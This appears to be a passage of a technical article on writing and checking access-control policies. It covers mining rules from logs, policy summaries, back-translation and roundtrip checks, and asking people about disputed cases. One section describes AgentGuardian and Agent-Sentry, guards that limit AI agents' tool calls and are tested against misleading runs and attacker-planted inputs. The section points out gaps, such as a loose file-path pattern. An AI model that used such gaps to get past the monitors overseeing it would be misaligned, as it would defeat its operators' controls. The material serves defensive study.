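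A person can contribute knowledge that is not in the document. Another model might detect that `isProducer` doesn't specify whose producer, but it can't determine whether the musician wants her band to be able to stream. The musician can also answer AutoCedar's question about whether a list of permitted cases is complete. That question comes up only when the answer isn't in the document, so a reviewing model has to guess.

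People make mistakes too. Lahiri reports that automated tests found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed. The amount of reading is also a problem, since the healthcare requirements alone contain 368 sentences about access. It would make sense to have models from different companies check whether each condition matches its sentence. The person responsible for the system would then answer the questions the document leaves open, such as which relationships the schema has to record, whether each list is complete, and who may perform actions it doesn't mention.

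## Specifications inferred from logs and observed behaviour

Some organizations have no requirements document to build a specification from, or only one that is years out of date, but most of them have logs of who did what. Specification mining infers a specification from these logs, assuming that what people and programs usually do is what they should do.

### Learning rules from programs that mostly work

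The idea dates from 2002, when Ammons, Bodík and Larus tried to spare programmers the work of writing formal specifications in *Mining Specifications*. They reasoned that a program that has passed some tests generally uses a software library correctly, even if it still has bugs. Their tool records a program's calls to the library, learns a diagram of which call may follow which, and removes the steps that programs rarely take. A person inspects the result, and a verifier can check other programs against it.

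A server program has to open a network connection, use it and close it. One sample program nearly always does this, but under a rare condition it stops without closing the connection. Most recorded runs end correctly, so a tool that derives rules from these runs produces the rule that closing comes last. A verifier that examines every path through the program can then find the path that breaks this rule.

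One test of specification mining used 16 programs that copy and paste text in X11, a windowing system. A written convention requires each program to pass on a certain timestamp when it copies. The tool could not learn this rule from all the programs at once because five of them broke it, so an expert started with one program that looked correct and added the others one at a time. Of the 15 programs added, 11 departed from the rule as learned so far. In six cases the learned rule was still too narrow, in three the program had a harmless reason to differ, and in two the program had a real bug. Departures from a mined rule are therefore worth investigating, but fewer than a fifth of those in this test were bugs.

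Ammons and colleagues also explain why good examples alone cannot determine the right rule. Any finite set of examples fits both a narrow rule that allows only those examples and wider rules. A specification miner therefore needs another criterion for choosing among them, such as favouring short rules or frequent behaviour. That criterion may be wrong, and Gabel and Su report in *Testing Mined Specifications* that mining tools commonly infer false specifications.

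### From log entries to access rules

Xu and Stoller applied the idea to access rules in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014). Their algorithm takes a log and a table of facts about users and resources. They illustrate it with three log entries about the gradebook for a course, CS601. A lecturer added a score and read a score, and a teaching assistant added a score.

The algorithm picks one entry as a seed, here the lecturer adding a score, and lists what the lecturer and the gradebook have in common. They belong to the same department, and the lecturer teaches the gradebook's course. The algorithm replaces "CS601" with "a course this person teaches" so that the rule covers other courses too. This produces two candidate rules, one that lets lecturers and assistants add scores for courses they teach and one that lets lecturers add and read them. The algorithm tries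 merging the two but rejects the result because it would let the assistant read scores, which the assistant never does in the log. It then simplifies each rule by dropping conditions and removes any rule that another one covers. The final rule lets anyone who teaches a course add and read its scores.

That rule lets the assistant read scores. The generalization happens to match the policy behind the example, but a university that lets assistants enter scores without reading them could have produced the same three entries.

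Xu and Stoller choose between possible policies with a score, which in outline is

$$Q(P) = \text{size}(P) + w_o \cdot \text{excess}(P) + w_u \cdot \text{missing}(P).$$

A lower score is better. The size grows with the number of elements in the rules. The excess measures how much the policy allows that is not in the log, and the last term measures how much of the log it would deny. The user sets the weights $w_o$ and $w_u$. A useful policy needs some excess, because a log shows only the permissions that someone has used.

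Xu and Stoller had no real logs, so they generated logs from known policies. When a log contained every request the policy allowed, their mining algorithm recovered all four of their hand-written policies exactly. When it contained 60% of them, the mined and original policies both allowed about 95% of the requests that either one allowed.

### Fifty refunds and three rules that fit them

Suppose the refund shop has lost its written rules but still has a log of 50 different refunds, all issued by agents. Forty were for up to 100 dollars, some with approval and some without. The other ten were for 101 to 300 dollars, all with a manager's approval. Three rules that fit this log are compared here with what the shop wants:

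| Rule | Requests allowed | Allowed but unwanted | Wanted but denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,000 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Agents, up to 300 dollars | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Agents, up to 300 dollars, with approval above 100 | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| What the shop wants | 600 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule allows the same number of requests as the shop wants to allow, so counting permitted requests would not reveal its two mistakes. It wrongly allows 200 unapproved refunds of 101 to 300 dollars and wrongly denies 200 approved refunds of 301 to 500 dollars.

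A simplified version of Xu and Stoller's score shows how a miner would choose. Let the size be the number of comparisons in a rule, and let each allowed request that is not in the log cost $w$. None of the rules denies anything in the log, so the last term is zero. The scores are

$$1 + 1950w, \qquad 2 + 550w, \qquad 4 + 350w.$$

The first rule wins if $w$ is below 1/1400, the second if it is between 1/1400 and 1/100, and the third if it is above 1/100. The log does not determine $w$, so whoever sets it is choosing how much access to grant, perhaps without realizing it.

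The policy the shop wants has four comparisons and allows 550 requests that are not in the log, so it scores $4 + 550w$. That is worse than the second rule at every weight, so the miner would never choose the right policy from this log. If the log included one approved refund of 500 dollars, it would rule out both 300-dollar limits, and the miner could then choose the right policy.

The log covers only 50 of the 600 requests the shop wants to allow, or about 8%. *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) presents Rhapsody, a miner designed to avoid overly permissive rules when logs are this sparse. Rhapsody might well reject "agents" as too broad, but it could not infer the 500-dollar limit, because the log contains no evidence of it.

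If the shop adopts a mined rule as its specification, a solver can still prove that a policy meets it. The proof then certifies that the policy agrees with past behaviour, as generalised by the mining algorithm's criteria for choosing rules.

### Misuse that becomes permission, and rare access that disappears

Cotrini Jimenez gives the example of an organization whose users should have only the permissions of their own department. By mistake, the enforced policy gives Bob a permission from another department and withholds it from Charlie, who should have it. A log would record Bob's use as authorized and Charlie's attempts as denied. A policy mined on the assumption that the log is correct would preserve both mistakes.

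Frequency helps distinguish misuse from legitimate access only if misuse is rare and legitimate access is common. Suppose the shop's log also contains two one-off refunds, one of 450 dollars by an agent with approval and one of 60 dollars by a contractor. A miner that keeps rare entries will let contractors issue refunds, while one that discards them will stop agents from issuing large refunds that the shop wants to allow. Xu and Stoller's algorithm can report such entries as suspected errors for a person to judge, which is sensible because the log doesn't show which refund was legitimate. Misuse that has become routine would not look suspicious, because its entries would be common.

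There is also a circularity in checking a policy against a specification mined from the system it governs. Suppose policy A is running, which lets agents refund up to 500 dollars without approval, and agents regularly do so. Let $H$ be the set of requests in the log that succeeded. Policy A allowed all of them, so

$$H \subseteq \mathrm{sem}(A).$$

If the shop uses $H$ as a floor, policy A is bound to pass, as any policy would when checked against a floor inferred from the log it produced. A correct new policy would fail because it denies unapproved refunds that agents have been making. A correction loop like AutoCedar's would then prompt the model to loosen the correct policy.

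Testing a mined policy on later activity avoids the most obvious form of this problem. In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, Sanders and Yue (2019) used 4.7 million log events from 38 people at a software company over 16 months. They mined a policy from one period, usually 30 days, then measured how much access it wrongly denied and how much it granted that nobody used in the next period. On a combined measure of these errors, where 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.997, compared with 0.927 for a simpler method based on roles.

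This is good evidence that past use predicts later use. But the score counts any access that someone later used as correct, including misuse. It also doesn't show how much unused access remains. At one of the stricter settings, the policy granted about 5% of the access that nobody used, or roughly 25 million of the 510 million possible combinations of user, action and circumstances. A more generous setting denies people less of the access they need but leaves more unused access in place.

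### Amazon's policies from activity logs

Besides checking finished policies, Amazon's Access Analyzer can draft one from past activity. It reads the log of a person's or program's actions in Amazon's cloud and produces a template with the permissions used. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* tells users to review the template and add or remove permissions before they attach it. They need to, because the log has several gaps:

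- The template does not list individual actions on stored data, such as reading a file in S3.
- It always leaves out `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to a service, because the log doesn't track it.
- For some services it names only the service, and the user has to add the actions.
- It often has placeholders where the user must enter which resources the permission covers.

The tool also reads denied actions, so a failed attempt might add a permission that the old policy rightly denied. AWS tells customers not to use the feature for auditing.

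The tool looks back at most 90 days and, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas*, processes at most 100,000 log files or 25 gigabytes. A task that someone performs once a year has about a one in four chance of falling within a given 90-day period. AWS recommends the shortest possible period so that the tool finishes sooner. Sanders and Yue's data suggest that a short period can miss many of the actions users perform. The average active user performed 66 different actions in the first month, but the average over the full 16 months was 168.

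### Mined rules in plain English

Managers who could judge whether mined rules grant appropriate access find the rules hard to read. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) describes LANTERN, a system built to address this. A language model writes the code that reads an organization's log files, an improved version of Xu and Stoller's algorithm finds the rules, and a language model summarizes them in English.

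Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the whole job to a language model. It did reasonably well on logs of up to about 400 entries, got much worse beyond 500, and produced no rules from a log of 5,000. Newer models could probably handle longer logs, but an ordinary algorithm already does this part in seconds.

On synthetic logs from an organization with attribute-based rules, LANTERN's rules covered every logged permission once the log had about 600 to 800 entries. On logs from a simulated older system, in which each file has its own list of users, coverage levelled off at 80% to 89%. Kumar and colleagues regard the uncovered permissions as individual exceptions that the miner was right to ignore. That may be true of some, but in a real organization others could be permissions that people need, such as a single accountant's access to a particular file.

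A rule that lets everyone do everything covers any log completely, so evaluating mined rules also requires measuring how much access they grant beyond the log. Kumar and colleagues do not report this. In one comparison, the miner produced 13 rules from 600 entries and only two from 10,000. The full policy behind the synthetic data has 12 rules, although some tests used simpler versions. The coverage figure does not show whether the two rules are a concise summary or far too permissive.

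To test the summaries, Kumar and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the formal rules. Average accuracy ranged from 90.0% to 99.8% across five sets of 3 to 29 rules. The lowest score was for the smallest set, where the summary wrongly merged two overlapping rules. A manager who approved that summary would have approved different rules from those the computer enforces. The scores measure how well the English matches the mined rules, so a perfect summary of a bad rule would score 100%. Such a summary is still useful, because a manager who reads in plain English that contractors may issue refunds can object.

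### Learning limits from an AI agent's runs

Developers can record an AI agent's test runs if it has no history of human use to learn from. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) did this with two applications, a research assistant and an IT support tool. During a trial period, it records which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs. It groups similar inputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 condenses each group into text patterns that later inputs must match. The resulting policy also limits the order of calls, the time of day, and how long the agent may take.

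AgentGuardian learned from 60 ordinary runs of each application. Abaev and colleagues then tested it on 40 more ordinary runs and 10 misleading ones per application:

| Result | Research assistant | IT support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading runs missed | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Ordinary runs wrongly blocked | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Ordinary runs that failed because the agent made an error | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

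In the last row, the agent had invented a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool, and AgentGuardian flagged it. That is useful, but 20 misleading runs are too few to estimate how often attacks would succeed. AgentGuardian missed 2 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Some of the misleading inputs were also easy to spot, such as an email address with two @ signs, where a careful attacker would supply a valid address. One of the ordinary examples sends a report to a Gmail account, and a pattern loose enough to accept new Gmail users would also accept an attacker's account.

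One of the published policies shows how a learned limit can be both too strict and too loose. It lets the agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, apparently because the earliest and latest recorded runs fell at those times. A legitimate job at 07:30 would fail. The policy is also supposed to restrict the agent to text files in two folders, "Cars" and "AI", with this pattern:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
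```

The vertical bars separate three alternatives. The last one matches any path without a space, so the agent can read `./Salaries/2026.txt`. That alternative also covers the first two, which therefore have no effect. This is the same fault as a shadowed rule, and a solver could have found it without knowing what the agent was for.

AgentGuardian learned stricter patterns from more data. Its pattern for the file-writing tool accepted any text after 10 runs but was much narrower after 60. The runs must still be trusted, however many there are, because Abaev and colleagues assume that nobody misuses the agent during the trial period. They suggest that administrators exclude rare inputs or review them by hand, which brings back the problem of telling misuse from rare but legitimate use.

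Agents choose how to do a task, and Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that different ways of reaching the same goal can require different permissions. A log of an agent's runs records the route one model took. If the developer switches models, a policy learned from that log may block the new model's route, even if that route is safer.

Other systems combine logs with other evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which uses past behaviour, the user's request and the source of each input. This could distinguish an email address the user typed from one an attacker planted in a web page. *VEPA* (2026) has a language model propose changes to an agent's rules, then verifies each change and replays earlier cases before accepting it. Replay protects behaviour that worked before, but someone still has to decide which earlier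 cases were handled correctly.

### Finding permissions that nobody uses

Logs are most useful for finding access that a policy doesn't need to grant. The company that Sanders and Yue studied used 77 of Amazon's services and let its staff do anything in all of them. Over the 16 months, the average person used about 23. Removing each person's access to the services they hadn't used, about 54 on average, would greatly limit what a thief could do with a stolen password, without anyone having to write a specification first. Some people would lose access they turned out to need, but Cotrini Jimenez notes that users usually notice missing permissions quickly, though emergency access is an exception.

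A reviewer can also use a mined rule as a first draft to correct. Suppose the refund shop is running policy A, which allows 1,000 requests, when it records the 50 refunds. The strictest of the three mined rules allows 400, and a solver can describe the 600 requests that policy A allows and the rule does not. These are 400 unapproved refunds of 101 to 500 dollars and 200 approved refunds of 301 to 500 dollars. The log contains no refunds from either group. The manager, who knows why, can remove the first group from the policy and keep the second, so that the policy allows exactly the 600 requests the shop wants to allow.

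## Showing people what a policy allows, and testing the specification itself

The refund shop's manager could correct the mined rule because the 600 disputed requests fell into two groups, each with a plain description. Someone who has only the policy text has to work out such groups without help. People often misread what a policy allows, although only they can say what they intended.

### How well people read policies

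Vatsa and colleagues measured this with 41 software engineers and graduate students, in the same paper where they had models rebuild 587 AWS policies. Participants answered questions about policies in IAM, AWS's older policy language, first from the raw text and then with PolicySummarizer, a tool that computes a short description of what a policy allows.

The policy in the first task had several restrictive statements and one broad statement that opened every storage area, or "bucket". Participants had to list everything the policy opened and name one path outside the reports bucket. In the second task, they compared two versions of a policy and listed the paths that the new version added and removed. The versions looked different but were equivalent, so the right answer for both lists was "none".

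| Question | Correct from the raw text | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy opens | 25 (61%) | 41 (100%) |
| Name a path outside the reports bucket | 29 (71%) | 35 (85%) |
| List the added paths | 18 (44%) | 39 (95%) |
| List the removed paths | 16 (39%) | 38 (93%) |

Most people who read the raw text therefore misjudged a rewrite that didn't change what the policy allowed. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that a solver could have settled the second task with one equivalence check. The result is good evidence that people misread policies, but it doesn't show how well they would understand a summary of a real change.

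Everyone worked from the raw text first, because the summary would have given the answers away. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing the same policy twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate this effect from the question about a path outside the reports bucket, which 12 people got wrong at first and where the number of correct answers then rose by six. If people correct half of their mistakes on a second look, 28 or 29 would have been right about removed paths without the tool, compared with 38 with it.

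That estimate may be too low. The paper's p-value for the question, 0.180, implies that ten people improved and four got worse. If a second look had the same effects on the other questions, about 35 people would have been right about removed paths. The summary probably helped, but the jump from 39% to 93% may well overstate how much.

With the summary in front of them, all 41 participants listed the policy's scope correctly, yet six could not name one path outside the reports bucket. Participants could list the scope by copying the summary, without understanding it. The study also covered only two policies. Its participants came from the researchers' professional networks and rated their experience with IAM as moderate. Administrators who work with such policies every day might do better from the raw text.

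### How PolicySummarizer computes a summary

In the paper's example, a musician wants the public to read only certain songs and lyrics. The policy allows everyone to read everything, then denies reading any file except those whose names start with "mp3s/A1/" and end in ".mp3", or start with "lyrics/A1/" and end in ".txt". PolicySummarizer handles it in five steps:

1. It translates the policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.
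2. It turns the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states and arrows that reads a file name one character at a time. The reading ends in an "accepting" state only if the policy allows access to that file.
3. It removes the states one by one until a single arrow leads from start to finish. The label on that arrow is a text pattern that matches exactly the allowed names. For the musician's policy, this pattern has more than 4,000 characters.
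4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrites the pattern in a shorter form. Here it needs only two alternatives, one for songs and one for lyrics.
5. The tool counts how far the short pattern and the exact one overlap. If the overlap is below a threshold that the user sets, the tool discards the short pattern and shows the exact one.

The measure of overlap is the Jaccard score. If $X$ is the set of names that the exact pattern matches and $Y$ the set that the short one matches, the score is

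$$J(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}.$$

The score is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. If the model left out the dots before "mp3" and "txt", any of 95 printable characters could stand where the dot should be. The short pattern would then match about 95 times as many names and score about 0.01.

The score is much less sensitive to a small error, even a dangerous one. Suppose a summary for the refund shop describes the 600 intended requests and one more, a contractor's refund of 1,000 dollars. The summary scores 600/601, or 0.998, although the extra request may be the one a thief would make.

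A pattern can match infinitely many file names, so for AWS policies the tool counts only names of up to 100 characters. Each extra character multiplies the number of possible names by 95, so almost 99% of the names it counts for a pattern like the musician's have exactly 100 characters. A summary that was right about those names and missed every shorter one would score about 0.99, even though few real files have names that long.

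Vatsa and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold of 1 for important reviews. They tested 746 policies for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and kept the best of five attempts for each. The short pattern matched exactly for 689 policies, had essentially no overlap for 34, and fell in between for 23. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would have let through only three more summaries, so the stricter threshold appears to have little downside. With a threshold of 1, the reviewer of the other 57 policies gets the exact pattern, which is correct but may be too long to read.

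The summaries describe only which files a policy gives access to, not who gets access or what they may do with the files. If the musician's policy also let the public delete the same songs, the summary would not change. Vatsa and colleagues say the method could also cover people, actions and conditions. A summary for the refund shop would need all three, since its policies differ in who may refund how much.

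### Translating each rule back into English

A summary shows what a whole policy does, but a reviewer may want to know whether each rule matches the sentence it came from. Habib and colleagues check this by back-translation. Their system writes policies for Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a US standard that represents a policy as a graph. For each sentence, a language model fills in a form that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. An ordinary program then turns the forms into a policy.

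To check the result, another ordinary program turns each rule into an English sentence using a fixed template. A language model then compares this sentence with the source sentence, using the two preceding source sentences only to work out what words such as "he" refer to. It checks whether the source states this rule, and whether the rule names the same resource or a broader, narrower or different one. Any mismatch goes to a person with a one-line reason.

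Habib and colleagues first planted 650 errors in existing policies, and the check found 94.6% of them. It found 109 of the 120 rules that named too broad a resource, such as a patient's whole record instead of a medical identifier. It also flagged 2.3% of correct permissions and 26% of correct obligations, which are rules about what the system must do when something happens, though many of the flagged obligations seem to have contained real mistakes.

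The researchers then ran the check on their system's own output, 1,148 rules from 714 sentences. It sent 75 sentences to a person:

| Sentences | In the output | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| With an error | 31 | 26 |
| With a minor problem | 133 | 24 |
| Correct | 550 | 25 |

A reviewer reads about a tenth of the sentences and sees most of the errors, largely because of a few simple tests that run alongside the model. In 18 of the 31 errors, the system had recorded a permission or duty only as a fact about what contains what, which leaves no rule to translate back. The simple tests look for this, for instance by flagging a sentence with "may" or "must" that produced no permission or duty. The check as a whole found 17 of these 18 errors.

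It found only one of the four dropped conditions in the real output. None of the planted errors was a dropped condition, so the 94.6% doesn't measure how well it catches them. A model can easily accept a rule that is missing its condition, because the rule still sounds like its source. For example, "Agents may refund up to 500 dollars" repeats most of the words in "Agents may refund up to 500 dollars with a manager's approval".

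The judging model had also filled in the forms. A model from another family, using the same simple tests, found 24 of the 31 errors on its own, and the two models together missed only four.

Even a perfect judge could compare a rule only with the source text. If the shop's document omitted approval, policy A's rule would match it exactly. If the document left out a permission that agents need, there would be no rule to translate and nothing to flag. The judge would also miss an exception ten pages later, because it is given only one sentence and the two before it.

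The English sentence may also describe a stricter rule than the one the computer enforces. NIST's Policy Machine, the engine that runs these policies, cannot check conditions. The ordinary export therefore grants conditional permissions whether or not their conditions hold, which makes 98 of 715 permissions too broad. A reviewer could approve "Students may register before registration closes", and the engine would let them register afterwards too. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions so that the application can handle them.

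### From English to a formula and back again

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check a formula against a written rule without already having a correct formula. A model translates the rule into a formula. In a fresh conversation, it translates the formula back into English, and in another it translates that English into a second formula. An SMT solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, which it can settle without relying on a language model to judge whether two English sentences agree. If the formulas aren't equivalent, the model identifies the first step that changed the meaning, redoes that step and the later ones, and tries again up to three times.

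When Claude Opus 4.6 did every step on 150 rules from the Texas traffic code, the two formulas agreed for 45% of rules at first and 85% after repairs. GPT-5.2 was worse at finding the faulty step and picked the first translation 83% of the time. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did the other steps, agreement after repairs rose from GPT-5.2's 83% to 91%.

These figures measure whether the two formulas agree, not whether either is correct. In more than half of its diagnoses on the traffic rules, Claude attributed the error to the last translation. Redoing that step doesn't change the first formula, which is the one someone would use. Part of the rise from 45% to 85% therefore does not reflect any improvement in the formulas people would use.

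A small human check suggests that agreement is still some evidence that a formula is faithful to the written rule. One of the researchers judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that had failed, so most of the failures were false alarms about the first formula. An automatic comparison of the English texts was less favourable, rating about 16% of the passing rules as contradicting their source or unrelated to it, but the model used for it is unreliable on legal text.

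Amrollahi and colleagues point out that the method cannot detect a condition that the first step drops and the last step does not restore. Suppose the model translates "agents may refund up to 500 dollars with a manager's approval" into policy A, which omits the approval requirement. The English version of policy A omits it too, so the second formula is policy A again and the solver reports that the two are equivalent. Habib and colleagues' judge could still catch the omission, because it compares the rule with the original sentence.

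### Asking about cases where readings differ

Readers can overlook a missing condition in a rule, but they may notice it when they see a concrete request. TiCoder, which asks programmers about inputs on which candidate programs disagree, chooses its questions so that each answer rules out as many candidates as possible. As Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain, it runs every test, meaning an input with a proposed output, on every candidate. If $n_+$ programs pass a test and $n_-$ fail it, the test's score is

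$$\frac{\min(n_+, n_-)}{\max(n_+, n_-)}.$$

The score is 1 if the test splits the candidate programs evenly and 0 if they all agree. An even split removes half of the candidates whatever the user answers.

Access policies are better suited to this than ordinary programs because, given any two drafts that differ, a solver can find a request that one allows and the other denies. Asking about an unapproved refund of 300 dollars was enough to reject policy A. A draft with "less than 500 dollars" instead of "at most 500 dollars" is harder to catch, because it is wrong only about a request for exactly 500 dollars. A tester picking requests at random would almost certainly miss that request, but a solver comparing the draft with a correct one has to return it, because the two drafts differ on no other request.

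The evidence that such questions help comes from the small study in which TiCoder raised correct judgements from 40% to 84%. Lahiri calls the 15 participants professional developers, but the study's table lists nine as academics. Each participant did three tasks, each with a different assistant, and had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. Participants chose correctly 84% of the time when the assistant first asked whether two proposed test results were right. When they had to supply the results themselves, they chose correctly 64% of the time, which is not significantly better than with no questions.

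A task from Fakhoury and colleagues helps explain the difference. The program had to find the smallest whole number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. The researchers warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. For the same reason, it may be safer to ask a manager "Should an agent be able to do this?" than "The policy allows this. Is that right?", even if the first question takes more thought.

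A mistaken answer also makes TiCoder discard the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question.

The first question improves accuracy the most. A larger test replaced the user with a reference program that always answered correctly. On one benchmark, a single question raised the share of problems for which GPT-4's top suggestion was right from 67% to 82%, and four more questions raised it only to 84%. For about 13% of the problems, none of the model's 100 candidates was correct, so no question could have led to a right one.

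*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to network access lists, in which the first matching rule wins. A model may write a new rule correctly, but the list's behavior still depends on where someone inserts it. This matters in practice, since one access list at a large cloud provider had more than 100 pairs of overlapping rules. The tool finds an input that the list would handle differently if the rule were in one position rather than another, and shows the user both outcomes to choose between. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so a new rule that overlaps with 100 existing ones would need at most seven questions. The prototype handles only the top and bottom of a list, and Mondal and colleagues call it a toy demonstration.

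A concrete case can also change what people want. Monteiro and Das (2026), in *Sketch-based Access Control*, had 14 people draw rules for a smart office, and a model turned the drawings into policies. Participants' preferences shifted as they considered specific situations, and some realized only then that a thermostat could reveal private information. The finished system therefore tests each policy with short scenarios at its limits, such as a guest trying to use the front camera at 11 p.m., and shows whether the policy allows the request, denies it, or is ambiguous. If a question, such as one about a refund of minus 5 dollars, leads the refund shop's manager to a new decision, the shop should add that decision to the specification so that the next policy follows it too.

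### Testing a specification with altered answers

Cases that a person has already decided can also test the specification. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, defines two tests that need no program at all, only inputs with known right outputs. A specification is correct, or sound, if it accepts every right output. It is complete to the extent that it rejects wrong ones, which the test makes by altering the right ones. (These terms describe a specification here, not the analysis that a solver performs.) For a set of altered outputs,

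$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{altered outputs that the specification rejects}}{\text{all altered outputs}}.$$

Lahiri applied this to the specification for finding the elements two lists share, which reviewers had labelled strong. One test used the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], which share 4 and 5. The specification correctly accepted [4, 5] and rejected [6]. But it also wrongly accepted [4] and [5], and its score was 0.6.

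Another specification labeled "strong" was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so a program could satisfy it by returning a million every time.

In three further cases, a specification failed because of a mistake in the test. In one, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. (Lahiri's later article counts two such cases.) When a specification and an example disagree, a person has to check both.

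The tool could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications, and it used three tests for each, with at most five altered outputs per test. For those 64, the scores mostly agreed with the human labels. The alterations were simple, such as dropping a list element or adding a small number. Lahiri has since stressed that a good test needs alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make.

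This is easier for access policies, because a decision can be changed in only one way, from "allow" to "deny" or the reverse. Suppose the manager has decided four requests. One specification for the shop has all three ceilings but lacks the floor for approved refunds. The other is the faulty one that omits the requester's role.

| Request | Manager's decision | Specification without the second floor | Specification without the role |
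|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 80 dollars, no approval | Allow | Requires "allow" | Requires "allow" |
| Agent, 300 dollars, approved | Allow | Accepts either | Requires "allow" |
| Agent, 300 dollars, no approval | Deny | Requires "deny" | Requires "deny" |
| Contractor, 60 dollars, no approval | Deny | Requires "deny" | Requires "allow" |

The first specification is sound on these cases but incomplete, and the second row shows which floor is missing. The second specification contradicts the manager's decision in the last row. A solver had proved that a policy matched this specification on all 4,000 requests, so the policy and the specification are both wrong on that case.

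Such cases would take little work to add to AutoCedar, in which a program computes the floors and ceilings and the reviewer never judges them directly. If the musician had decided that another band's producer may not download the album, the condition `isProducer` would have failed at once.

*MutDafny* (2025) describes a related test that alters the program instead of its output. If a program with a planted mistake still verifies, the specification may be too weak. The refund shop could delete conditions from a correct policy one at a time and check each result. Deleting the approval condition gives policy A, and if that still passes, the shop's ceilings don't require approval. This method needs no decided cases, but someone has to judge each altered policy that passes, since some may be acceptable.

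### How much a set of cases can establish

A manager's answers are evidence about the requests they cover, and extending them to other requests takes an assumption. Suppose the manager reviews a policy's decisions on 30 requests drawn at random from the 4,000. Policy A decides 400 of the 4,000 wrongly, so the chance that it gets all 30 right is only about

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04.$$

For the policy that wrongly denies an approved refund of exactly 500 dollars, the chance of missing the error is $1 - 30/4000$, or more than 99%. Testing cases at the limits of a rule catches such errors far more often, but whoever chooses the cases has to know or guess which limits might be wrong.

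A general statement such as "contractors may not issue refunds" covers far more requests, and a solver can prove that a policy obeys it. But the proof doesn't show whether the statement itself is right, since the manager may have forgotten that a contractor runs the refund desk on Sundays.
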